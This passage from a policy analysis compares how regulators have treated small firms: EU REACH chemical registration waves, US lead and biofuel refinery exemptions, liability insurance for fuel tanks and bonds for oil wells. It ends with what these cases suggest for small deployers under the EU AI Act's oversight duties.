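The evidence from factories fits this reasoning, though it is less direct than the evidence on farm sizes. Becker and Henderson found that large plants built before the rules benefited from grandfathering, and that this exemption contributed to environmental damage. Small new plants also had lighter duties, so only plants that were both large and new faced the full rules.

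However, Becker and colleagues found that the oldest groups of plants tended to spend the most on pollution control relative to their output. Their equipment was probably dirtier, and many had lost their exemption by expanding. Old plants in failing counties also had to install the "reasonably available" controls, so grandfathering only reduced their obligations.

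## Two timetables for small firms: EU chemical registration and US fuel refineries

A phase-in, unlike grandfathering, should end with every firm under the full duty, but not every phase-in does. The European Union closed its eleven-year registration of existing chemicals in May 2018, as originally scheduled. Small US oil refineries were due to join a biofuel programme in 2011, but 29 of them received exemptions for 2025.

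### Europe's chemicals in three waves

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, took effect in 2007. It covers companies that make or import at least one tonne of a chemical a year. According to the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH*, they must collect safety information about the chemical, use it to manage the risks, pass it on to users and file it in a registration dossier with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). A company that has not registered a chemical as required may not sell it.

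ECHA expected companies to register about 30,000 chemicals, too many to test and document at once, so the law split them into three waves. The most hazardous chemicals and those in the largest quantities came first, according to *The ECHA Expects Up to 70,000 Registrations of Little Known Chemicals*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The 2018 figures in the table are from ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018), and the 2010 figures are rounded figures from ECHA.

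| Deadline | Chemicals due | Chemicals registered | Registrations | Registrations per chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | The most hazardous, and the largest quantities | about 3,400 | about 20,000 | about 6 |
| 2013 | The next largest quantities | 2,998 | 9,030 | 3 |
| 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes a year per company | 10,708 | 32,515 | 3 |

The first registration deadline applied to known carcinogens in quantities of one tonne a year or more. A small firm importing two tonnes a year of a carcinogen therefore had to register more than seven years before a large firm importing the same amount of a less hazardous substance.

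Only chemicals already on the market got this extra time. ECHA explained that a company introducing a new one after June 2008 had to register it immediately. This advantage for existing chemicals was temporary, unlike the permanent exemption an old factory can keep.

The timetable set no deadlines by company size. Small firms tend to sell small quantities, so ECHA expected them to register mainly in the last phase. In *Does the REACH 2018 registration deadline affect you?*, its registration director, Christel Musset, forecast a substantial number of registrations from small and inexperienced companies. Small and medium-sized firms filed three times as many registrations in 2018 as in 2013, but their share of the total fell from 19% to 16%. Large companies filed the other 84%, because they too sell many chemicals in small quantities. Most of the registrations given the longest delay were therefore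 for large companies' low-volume chemicals.

This would be wasteful if the only aim were to help small firms. But it protected the public better than a delay based on firm size, which would have let small importers put off registering carcinogens too. Ordering by hazard requires knowing the hazard in advance, and REACH existed partly because nobody did for many chemicals, so it used quantity as a substitute. A dangerous chemical that no one had studied could still wait until 2018 if each company sold less than 100 tonnes of it.

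### Splitting the cost of a dossier

Every company files its own registration, but companies that sell the same chemical share the safety data. One of them, the lead registrant, files the joint part of the dossier, and the others join as members. Of the 9,030 registrations for 2013, ECHA counted 2,156 from leads, 6,161 from members and 713 from companies acting alone.

Sharing divides the fixed compliance cost. If *k* companies register a chemical that costs *F* to test and document, then

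cost per company = *F* / *k* + the company's own paperwork

If *F* is €60,000, a company on its own pays all of it, while each of three companies pays €20,000. Ethanol had 214 registrations in the 2018 wave, which would bring each share below €300. ECHA also charged small companies lower fees, and one with fewer than ten staff paid about a twentieth of the standard fee. But the lower fee doesn't reduce the cost of the data, which for a rarely sold chemical is probably far more than the fee.

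The arrangement worked least well for the last wave, in 2018. ECHA forecast that fewer companies would sell each chemical and that less information about it would already exist, so fewer firms would have to pay for more testing. The 2018 average of three registrations per chemical was no lower than in 2013, but it was probably raised by the roughly 3,200 of the 10,708 chemicals that had been through an earlier wave, since these are probably the more widely sold ones.

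A member also depends on its lead to finish on time. If the lead did not, a company could apply for more time under one of four exceptions agreed by a group of officials and industry associations. Sixteen companies applied for this reason and eight succeeded. Far more, 638, applied because laboratories or others had not yet produced the required data, and 562 succeeded. In total ECHA accepted 576 applications, less than 2% of the 33,363 dossiers submitted by the deadline. The successful applicants still had to file by 31 May 2018 and got extra time only for the missing information. ECHA expected to settle every case within a year.

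### Complete dossiers with thin contents

By the end of August 2018 ECHA had rejected about 1% of the dossiers. But at that stage it checked only whether the dossiers contained the required information, which showed little about the quality of that information.

The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, compared the European Commission's 2018 review of REACH with other evaluations. It reported that most of them found dossier quality to be the main deficit, though industry's own position papers did not. The evaluations also agreed that REACH had taken a lot of work from everyone involved and that its long-term benefits were not yet measurable. The Commission's review proposed steps to improve dossiers and more support for small firms. ECHA wrote in its report on 2018 that it still lacked important safety information.

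According to the *Chemical Evaluation report* by the EEB, an environmental campaign group, national authorities had concluded that 126 of 196 chemicals under evaluation, or 64%, lacked the information to show that they were safe. The share among all registered chemicals is probably lower, because authorities tend to evaluate chemicals that already worry them. The figure also doesn't separate small companies from large ones.

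The loss of products is harder to see. ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018) reports that companies had registered 21,550 chemicals in eleven years, against a forecast of 30,000. They had submitted 88,300 dossiers, close to the forecast of 90,000. That is about four dossiers per chemical instead of the expected three, so the missing chemicals probably had very few sellers. These totals exceed the sum of the three waves, presumably because they include new chemicals and registrations between deadlines.

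Some companies may have stopped selling such chemicals because they had nobody to share the cost with. ECHA may also have overestimated how many obscure chemicals were on the market in the first place. Either would produce the same totals, but only the first would be a loss.

### Looser lead limits for small refineries

US refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s as a cheap way to raise octane, which stops fuel from igniting too early in the engine. The lead poisoned people, especially children. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in gasoline halved and the average level in Americans' blood fell from 16 to under 10 micrograms per decilitre, according to *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

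The EPA first limited lead in gasoline in 1973 and gave small refineries until 1977 to comply, because they needed longer to install equipment. In 1977 Congress gave them looser limits until 1 October 1982, while large refineries had to average 0.5 grams of lead per gallon from October 1980. A refinery counted as small if it could process no more than 50,000 barrels of crude oil a day and its owner's refineries no more than 137,500 in total, so a small plant owned by a large oil company did not qualify. About 60% of US refineries counted as small, according to Newell and Rogers (2003), *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*.

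| Gasoline output, barrels a day | Small refinery's limit, grams of lead per gallon |
|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 2.65 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 2.15 |
| 10,001 to 15,000 | 1.65 |
| 15,001 to 20,000 | 1.30 |
| Over 20,000 | 0.80 |

The scale replaced one large drop in the lead allowance with several smaller ones. When a refinery grew past 5,000 barrels a day, its allowance fell by half a gram per gallon, whereas it would have fallen by more than two grams if the full limit had applied at once.

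### The relief that almost became permanent

The House of Representatives had voted to make the special treatment permanent. The Senate wanted it to last five years, long enough for refineries to install equipment or make other plans, and the final law used the Senate's five years. From October 1982 the EPA could set whatever limit it judged appropriate, provided it considered the experience so far.

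In February 1982, during the Reagan administration's drive to cut regulation, the EPA asked whether it should relax the lead limits and proposed to suspend the October deadline. In August it proposed a permanent limit of 2.50 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline for small refineries and 1.10 for the rest. On 29 October, two days before the stricter limit was to start, it adopted 1.10 for everyone but gave small refineries until July 1983 to comply.

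The EPA changed its mind for several reasons. New health evidence suggested that lead was more harmful than previously thought. According to Newell and Rogers, some large refiners had already bought the equipment and wanted their small competitors to face the same limit. The EPA also estimated that under a permanent double standard, small refineries would take business from large ones because they could make leaded gasoline more cheaply. Their share of all gasoline lead would rise from 9% in 1982 to 34% in 1990, and total lead use in 1990 would be 23% higher than under a single limit. Mid-sized pig farms offset the gains from Iowa's large ones in the same way, but here the EPA forecast the shift and ended the double standard.

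The agency also found that 2.50 grams was far more than small refineries needed to offset their higher costs, and that the largest benefit would go to the few that had not yet invested.

Small refiners sued, arguing that they sold mostly in the countryside, where their lead did less harm. The court noted that, by their own figures, the refiners sold 23% of their output directly in urban areas and another 16% to pipelines, so at least 39% probably reached cities. It also noted that 2.1% of rural children had dangerous levels of lead in their blood, compared with 4.0% of all children. In January 1983 it upheld the common limit but struck down a stricter interim limit because the EPA had given too little notice of it.

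The relief therefore ended nine months late. The EPA accepted that its proposals had given small refineries some reason to put off their projects, much as the SEC's postponements of Section 404 had given small listed companies reason to delay. It granted one short extension and kept to the new deadline.

### Buying credits instead of equipment

The EPA made the deadline easier to meet by letting refineries trade lead credits. A refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to another, which could then use more. From July 1983, refineries of every size could trade with each other.

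Suppose a small refinery makes 2,000 barrels of leaded gasoline a day, or about 31 million gallons a year, and wants to use 2.10 grams of lead per gallon instead of 1.10. It needs credits for the extra gram per gallon, or about 31 million grams a year. Before 1985 credits typically cost less than a cent per gram, so the refinery would pay at most about $310,000 a year. The alternative was a processing unit that raises octane without lead. According to *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Kerr and Newell, 2001), a unit for 5,000 barrels a day, more than twice the capacity this refinery could use, cost at least about $2.6 million in 1986.

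Kerr and Newell followed 378 refineries from 1971 to 1995 to see when they bought this technology. Large refineries adopted it sooner, and a refinery 10% above the average size had about a 4% higher rate of adoption. The gap in adoption between low-cost and high-cost refineries widened in the years when they had flexibility over their individual lead use. Small, simple refineries were much less likely to invest in those years, as one would expect if buying credits was cheaper for them.

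Unlike an exemption, credits gave small refineries relief without adding to the total, because every extra gram of lead a small refinery used was one that another refinery had given up. Newell and Rogers report that credits flowed mainly from large refineries to small ones, and judge that small refineries were better off than they would have been under a uniform limit without trading. They estimate that the system saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

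Many of the smallest refineries closed anyway, only partly because of the lead rules. In 1981 the government had also ended oil price controls that favoured small plants. The number of refineries had grown from 268 to 324 under those controls, and it fell back within two years.

Enforcement was also harder than the EPA had planned for. It expected most violations to come from a few large refiners, but most came from a fairly large number of small ones and often involved small amounts of lead. Some sold credits based on production that never happened, and other refineries resold these credits before anyone noticed. In 1987, after the agency had begun auditing suspect refineries, it issued 17 notices of violation with proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

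By then the limit was 0.1 grams. Trading stopped at the end of 1987, and from 1988 every refinery had to meet the limit itself.

### An exemption that refineries could renew

The Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress created in 2005 and expanded in 2007, requires a set amount of biofuel, much of it corn ethanol, in the US fuel supply each year. Refiners and importers prove they have met their share by handing in credits. They earn credits by blending biofuel into their products, or buy them from someone who has.

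The law exempted small refineries until 2011. EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) describes how the exemption continued after that date. A refinery counts as small if it processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, whoever owns it, and many small refineries belong to large multinational companies.

Congress had allowed two kinds of extension. A refinery would get at least two more years if the Department of Energy found that the duty would cause it "disproportionate economic hardship". The department reported in 2009 that no refinery qualified, because all of them could buy credits in the same competitive market. The Senate told it to look again and ask small refineries for information. Its second study, in 2011, assumed that buying credits could cost more than earning them and found hardship at 14 refineries.

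The other route had no end date. A small refinery could petition the EPA "at any time" for a hardship extension, and the law did not define hardship. The EPA has repeatedly changed its interpretation.

| Period | How the EPA treated petitions |
|---|---|
| Before 2016 | In some decisions, a refinery had to show both unusually high costs and a threat to its viability. |
| From about 2016 | Congressional committees say that either should earn a 50% exemption. The EPA begins to grant full exemptions in such cases. |
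| 2022 and 2023 | The EPA denies 131 petitions, on the ground that refineries recover the cost in their prices. |
| August 2025 | After courts overturn the 2022 denials, the EPA issues decisions on 175 petitions under a new approach, some of them for 2016. |
| August 2026 | The EPA exempts 29 of 34 refineries for 2025, 18 of them fully and 11 by half. |

The EPA attributes part of the change around 2016 to "changing administration policies", and the later reversals also followed changes of president.

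The Supreme Court has ruled on the exemption twice. In *HollyFrontier v. Renewable Fuels Association* (2021), it held that a refinery could receive an "extension" even if its earlier exemption had lapsed. A refinery that had complied for several years could therefore become exempt again. In 2025 the Court decided only that the appeals court in Washington should hear challenges to the EPA's denials.

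The EPA also accepts petitions only from refineries that received the original exemption before 2011. In August 2026 it turned one away because it had not sent the required letter at the time. In practice, the relief has become a form of grandfathering for plants that were small when the programme began.

### Whether small refineries bear the cost

In 2022 the EPA reasoned that refineries all pay the same price for credits and that the price of fuel rises to cover them, so drivers bear the cost. If this is right, an exempt refinery gets a windfall. For example, if credits add ten cents to the market price of a gallon, an exempt refinery that sells 300 million gallons a year still collects the extra ten cents but buys no credits, and gains $30 million a year.

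In 2024 the appeals court in Washington overturned the denials because the EPA had not shown that each small refinery recovered the cost of its credits in each year. A refinery might, for example, buy its credits late and pay more than it had recovered. In 2025 the same court accepted that refiners can generally pass on the cost.

The EPA still thinks the principle holds nationally and in competitive markets, but says it lacks the price data to test it in every local market. It now relies mainly on scores from the Department of Energy, which assumes that a refinery recovers none of the cost when it assesses whether the refinery's viability is at risk. The EPA concedes that this probably overstates what refineries pay. Some exemptions therefore probably compensate refineries for a cost their customers have already covered, though the number is unknown.

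### Who makes up the exempted fuel

Until 2020 the EPA did not account for exemptions when it set the yearly volumes, so each one reduced the amount of biofuel in the country's fuel, and farmers and ethanol producers lost the sales. Since then the agency has estimated the exemptions in advance and raised everyone else's share to compensate.

Estimates of exemptions can be badly wrong. The EPA expected to exempt 990 million credits for 2025 but exempted 1.76 billion, because more refineries applied and their finances had changed (EPA, 2026).

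The agency has also been slow to settle what share of the exempted volumes larger refiners must make up. In September 2025 it proposed either all or half of the exempted volumes for 2023 to 2025, according to the Federal Register. The rule it adopted in March 2026 set the share at 70%, according to EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026). OPIS's *EPA Releases Full Guidance on Record High RVO for 2026, 2027* (2026) gives this as 0.99 billion credits for 2026 and 1.04 billion for 2027. That leaves about 0.9 billion credits unreplaced.

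The August decisions then left a gap of 770 million credits between the forecast and actual exemptions for 2025. In October the EPA proposed that larger refiners make up the whole gap, either half in 2026 and half in 2027 or all in 2027 (Cavale, 2026, *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions*). It asked for comments by 4 December 2026. The Renewable Fuels Association, which represents ethanol producers, has asked the appeals court to overturn both rounds of exemptions from August (AgWired, 2026, *RFA Files Challenge to Small Refinery Exemptions*).

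A refiner can't plan a year's credit purchases if it learns only later how many refineries the EPA has exempted and who must replace their share. The EPA extended the 2025 compliance deadline by 30 days so that the market could adjust, and says it may have to extend the 2026 deadline too.

### Why one timetable ended and the other did not

Each programme had a date in the law, so a fixed date can't be the whole explanation. The programmes differed in what a firm could do after the date. Under REACH, a company that had filed on time could ask for more time to supply a particular piece of missing data, on grounds that officials had defined beforehand. The biofuel law let a refinery ask every year for relief from the whole duty, on a ground the law didn't define. The lead rules were somewhere between the two. The EPA could have extended the relief in 1982, and almost did.

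The type of cost may matter just as much. Registering a chemical and installing equipment to replace lead are mostly one-off jobs, so extra years help a small firm prepare. Biofuel credits are a yearly expense. More time might let a refinery build its own blending facilities, but a refinery that can't afford this year's credits may be no better placed next year, and it will have the same reason to apply again. An AI oversight duty has both kinds of cost. Extra time helps a small deployer choose an overseer and set up its records, but it doesn't reduce the yearly cost of the overseer's hours.

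The order of the waves probably helped REACH too. By 2018 companies had already registered the most hazardous chemicals and worked out how to share data. Postponing the last wave would have mainly benefited large companies' minor products, which is a weak case for relief. The biofuel exemption, by contrast, gave the owners of a few dozen refineries a shared interest in keeping it, and each exemption could be worth millions of dollars.

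But competitors can push to end small firms' relief. Large refiners that had already paid for lead-free octane helped to end the small refineries' relief in 1982. When a postponement covers everyone, as with the EU's high-risk AI duties, no firms are in that position, because none has yet had to comply.

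## Insurance duties for small owners of fuel tanks and oil wells

A law can require small firms to carry insurance against the harm they might cause, instead of exempting them or giving them more time to comply. Insurers can then charge riskier firms more. The United States has done this for gas stations and oil producers, many of which are small, and economists have measured the effect on leaks and abandoned wells.

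### Why a firm with little to lose takes too little care

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the expected payment is only 1% of $100,000, or $1,000. If *x* is the cost of taking care, *p* the chance of an accident (which falls as *x* rises), *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets, then for a firm with *y* below *h*

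cost to society = *x* + *p* × *h*

cost to the firm = *x* + *p* × *y*

Suppose a $2,000 precaution would halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent $5,000 of expected harm but save the firm only $500, so the firm doesn't take it. The firm may also take up an activity that does more harm than good, because most of the harm falls on other people.

Now suppose the law requires $500,000 of insurance. A fair premium is $5,000 a year without the precaution and $2,500 with it, so the firm takes the precaution. The firm would not have chosen to buy this cover. Full cover for $1 million would cost $10,000, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the firm could never have paid itself.

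An insurance duty encourages care only if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. If the premium is the same whether or not the firm is careful, the firm has less reason to prevent accidents than it did without insurance, because the insurer will pay for them. In Shavell's 1986 model, a fully insured firm takes no care if its insurer can't observe its precautions.

Compulsory insurance can also exclude firms that ought to operate. Someone whose activity is worth more than the $10,000 of expected harm may not have $10,000 to pay in advance. Shavell therefore concludes that the best requirement may be less than full cover. The other option he considers, a minimum level of assets, is blunter because it keeps out every poor firm, including careful ones.

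### Tanks under gas stations

Before 1990 nearly all underground fuel tanks in the United States were single-walled bare steel, which rusts. Leaking gasoline can reach drinking water, and cleaning up a serious leak can cost more than a small station will ever earn. In 1988 the EPA required new tanks to resist corrosion and have a leak detector. Owners of existing tanks had until December 1993 to add a detector and until December 1998 to meet the corrosion standard or close their tanks.

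Owners also had to prove they could pay for a leak, usually with $1 million of insurance or membership of an approved state fund. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lists the deadlines for this proof.

| Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Fuel sellers with 1,000 or more tanks, and other owners worth $20 million or more | January 1989 |
| Fuel sellers with 100 to 999 tanks | October 1989 |
| Fuel sellers with 13 to 99 tanks at more than one site | April 1991 |
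| Other private owners | December 1993 |
| Most local governments | February 1994 |

The largest tank owners had to comply first, mainly because they could insure themselves, according to an EPA notice in the Federal Register (1994). The smallest originally had until 1990. GAO's *Ability of Underground Petroleum Storage Tank Owners to Comply* (1989), testimony by Congress's audit office, reports that the EPA was already planning to decide whether to postpone that date. In further testimony, GAO counted about 15 sources of tank insurance but thought many small firms were still unlikely to qualify.

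Deadlines came later for owners who had more trouble getting insurance, so a small station with an old steel tank could wait longest. Europe's chemical registration rules dealt with danger better by putting known carcinogens first.

Small businesses protested that having to buy insurance would put them out of business, and many states responded by setting up funds to pay for cleanup and damage to neighbours. The EPA's *Financial Responsibility* page reports about 40 such funds, which together raised about $1 billion a year. Owners typically paid $100 per tank a year, and a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon provided most of the rest of the money.

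The funds charged the same fee for a new fibreglass tank as for a rusting steel one. They nominally required members to meet the federal standards, but administrators often did not enforce this, according to an EPA official cited in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011). Refusing to pay a claim would have left the pollution in the ground.

### What happened when Michigan closed its fund

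By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois could not pay their claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan needed about $234 million more, faced public opposition to another tax, and closed its fund to new claims. From July 1995 every tank owner in Michigan had to buy private insurance. Neighbouring Indiana had enough money in its fund and made no changes.

Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one large insurer's yearly price ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Replacing three 25-year-old single-walled tanks a year earlier could save their owner about $3,300 in premiums, and Yin and colleagues estimate that doing so would cost about $2,700.

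They compared reported leaks in the three states before and after the change. The rates include sites that had closed.

| State | Cover from July 1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

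Leaks fell everywhere as owners removed old tanks to meet the federal deadlines. But Michigan's leak rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Across about 26,000 sites, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year. At $125,000 per cleanup, the saving over eight years is about $400 million.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. Those in Michigan cut the number of tanks they used by 16%, while the number in Illinois hardly changed. The other half came from sites that eventually closed. This is weaker evidence for insurance, because Michigan's closing sites had leaked 1.7 times as often as Illinois's before the switch.

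Michigan also started with more old tanks, so it had more to gain from the federal deadlines regardless of its insurance. The timing helps to address this doubt, because Michigan's leak rate was above Illinois's every year up to 1995 and below it in most years afterwards. Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks, but buyers normally test the soil before buying a station, and owners who failed to report a leak faced a penalty of $11,000 a day. Still, only one state made the change, and the researchers want to see the result repeated elsewhere.

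Small stations did not close in greater numbers in Michigan than in Illinois. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still in use fell from 90% to 34% in Michigan and from 88% to 31% in Illinois. Insurance cost a typical station $1,000 to $3,000 a year, too little to force a sound business to close. The equipment standards were probably a larger burden, since the industry itself believed only busy stations could afford the upgrades. In Illinois, the number of working sites dropped abruptly in 1999, just after the ten-year upgrade period ended. Michigan had no such drop, probably because its insurers had already given owners a reason to upgrade or leave.

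### Bonds for oil wells in Texas

An oil well that no longer produces must be plugged, or it can leak oil, salt water and methane. If its owner goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state has to plug it. The owner of a few nearly empty wells therefore has the same incentives as Shavell's $100,000 firm.

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to put up a bond, a promise by an insurer or bank to pay the state if the operator does not. According to the House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003), an operator could post $2 for each foot of well depth, or a single blanket bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. Cheaper alternatives included a yearly fee of 12.5% of the bond and, for operators with clean records who could not get a bond at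 a reasonable price, a flat $1,000.

The bond requirement took effect for each operator when it renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigns the renewal month, so similar firms became subject to the rule at different times for reasons unrelated to their wells. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares firms that had a bond with firms that did not yet need one, and uses Louisiana, which had no such change, as a further check.

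Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the share of operators that left the industry in each March-to-February year.

| Operators by output | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

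The bond raised the exit rate by about five to seven percentage points, after accounting for oil prices and the usual rate of departures. About 6,000 operators came up for renewal each year, so roughly 300 to 400 extra firms left.

Other firms took over many of their wells. Among the smallest three-fifths of operators, 15.6% of leases (the rights to produce oil from a piece of land) changed hands in the year of the bond, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. For their better leases the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and that production may have caused more damage than it was worth.

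Departing firms left behind about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter per lease. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% relative to Louisiana. The blowout result is the least certain because the records don't reliably identify the operator, so it is unclear whether the small firms caused the fall.

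Boomhower estimates that one orphan well causes about $120,000 of damage, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, and warns that the estimate depends on strong assumptions. At that figure, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would avoid about $19 million of damage a year.

### The small producers' objection

Small producers objected that they could not afford bonds, especially after insurance prices rose following the September 2001 attacks. In 2003 supporters of a bill to ease the rule told the Texas House that only a handful of operators had been able to use the $1,000 option because of bureaucratic obstacles. Opponents replied that some of the proposed fees would be below $1,000, less than a quarter of the cost of plugging one well.

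The objection has some force. Even the 12.5% fee on the smallest blanket bond came to $3,125 a year, which was about 12% of revenue for the largest operator in the smallest fifth (about $27,000 a year) and 0.3% for an operator with revenue of $1 million. An operator with one or two shallow wells could pay less by insuring them by depth, but the cost would still be large relative to its income.

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) found that small operators with the worst environmental records left the market, and that violations also fell among the small firms that stayed. This suggests that the firms that left were the ones the rule was meant to reach. The exit rate in 2003 was lower than in any of the previous five years, so some of these firms would probably have left soon anyway.

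However, insurers set the price partly by an operator's ability to pay for damage. A careful operator with no savings could therefore face a high premium and be excluded, as Shavell's model predicts. The evidence doesn't show how many of the 300 to 400 operators were careful but lacked savings. A flat exemption for small operators would have spared them, but also the firms that were leaving most of the orphan wells.

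### Bonds that are too small

The Texas bond covered only a fraction of the plugging costs it was meant to secure. Plugging one well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of research by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman. Even at the low end, plugging ten wells would cost $200,000, eight times the $25,000 blanket bond. Across the state, bonds total $565 million, while cleanup could cost $37.9 billion, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*.

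The number of orphan wells in Texas fell from 18,000 in 2002 to 7,000 in 2010, according to the law firm GDHM, but had risen above 11,000 by 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). State plugging work and oil prices also affect these totals, so they are a poor measure of the bond's effect.

When a well's bond is smaller than its cleanup cost, large firms have a reason to sell worn-out wells to small ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had changed owners were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, and wells that went to small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged. Some of these sales are sensible, because a small firm with low costs can keep a low-producing well running. But the pattern also fits risk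 migration, in which the cleanup duty moves to firms that can escape it through bankruptcy.

A blanket bond barely reflects this risk, because an operator posts the same amount for ten worn-out wells as for ten good ones. Utah now ties the amount to a company's output and the number of its wells at risk of becoming orphans, and limits blanket bonds for the riskiest operators, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). A small operator with sound wells can still pay the lower rate.

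### Whether insurers could do this for AI

Insurers might monitor small AI deployers as they did gas stations. *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?* argues that fines fail when small firms escape them through bankruptcy, and that mandates fail when regulators can't monitor every firm. Few regulators could check how every letting agency oversees its AI, but an insurer could ask for an agency's logs before renewing its policy.

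Tank insurance worked because insurers could inspect the precautions, verifying a tank's age, its material and whether it had a second wall. An insurer can likewise check which scoring product an agency uses, whether it keeps logs and whether someone has completed a training course. But it can't easily tell whether the lettings manager studies each red score or clicks past it. Shavell's 1986 paper gives a close parallel, a power company that insures its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, insurance weakens the company's reason to train them. Compulsory cover for AI deployers could weaken oversight in the same way.

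Insurers also need records of past losses to set a price, and tank insurers could use the leak histories of individual sites. No insurer will have claims data under the EU's oversight duty until the duty begins. Even then, claims may be a poor guide to harm, because many wronged applicants will never learn of the error. If one in fifty wronged applicants makes a claim, a premium based on claims will reflect about a fiftieth of the harm. The agency will then take too little care even if it has plenty of money.

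Losses from AI may also happen all at once. Tanks rust at different times, so an insurer can pay for a few leaks each year out of everyone's premiums. But a faulty update to a scoring product could harm applicants at a thousand agencies in the same week, and one insurer might cover many of those agencies.

Insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions may not apply to a tool that only scores applicants, so a small deployer has to check its own policy. A few specialist insurers sell separate cover for AI errors, but a requirement to buy it would be hard to justify while insurers can't base prices on how well a deployer oversees its system. Requiring a policy that excludes the relevant harm would add a cost without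 protecting anyone from it.

Insuring the provider would be easier, because an insurer could test one product instead of visiting a thousand agencies. Shavell similarly suggests extending liability for judgment-proof firms to a related party that has assets and some control over the risk. A provider's policy would not cover mistakes that the agency makes with a correct score. Agencies also can't always get this protection by contract, because Colorado voids some indemnity clauses in AI contracts.

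## The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendments

The EU regulates small deployers of AI without requiring them to carry insurance. Its AI Act of 2024 gives deployers of high-risk systems the same duties whatever their size, but makes allowances in its deadlines, paperwork and fines. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed all three. It took effect six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

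### What a deployer has to do

Article 26 of the Act lists most of a deployer's duties, and Article 27 adds an assessment for some deployers. Several duties depend on Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education.

| Duty | Which deployers of high-risk systems have it |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | All |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | All |
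| Use input data that is relevant and representative enough | Those that control the data |
| Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and stop using it if it presents a risk | All |
| Keep the logs for at least six months | Those that control the logs |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Employers |
| Tell people that the system makes or helps to make decisions about them | Those with an Annex III system |
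| Check that the system is in the EU's database | Public authorities |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance |

No duty in the table depends on headcount or revenue. The duties vary with who the deployer is and what it uses the system for, so a smaller firm can have the heavier burden. The letting agency, with twelve staff, would probably have to write the rights assessment because its software counts as credit scoring. A private manufacturer with a thousand staff that screens job applicants would not have to, because Article 27's list does not include hiring.

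In the assessment, the agency has to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. The agency must then notify the national authority. It can reuse the provider's assessment in similar cases, which should save a small firm much of the work.

Article 26 lets deployers organise oversight as they like, so a small firm can assign it to someone who also does other work. But for most systems that identify people remotely by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, so a security firm with one guard on duty can't comply.

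A small firm can also become a provider by accident. If the agency uses a general chatbot instead of the specialist software to score its applicants, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose, and the Act treats the agency as the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker would normally have to supply documents and technical help. But under the amended text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the maker does not have to do so if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The agency would then have to meet a provider's duties without that help.

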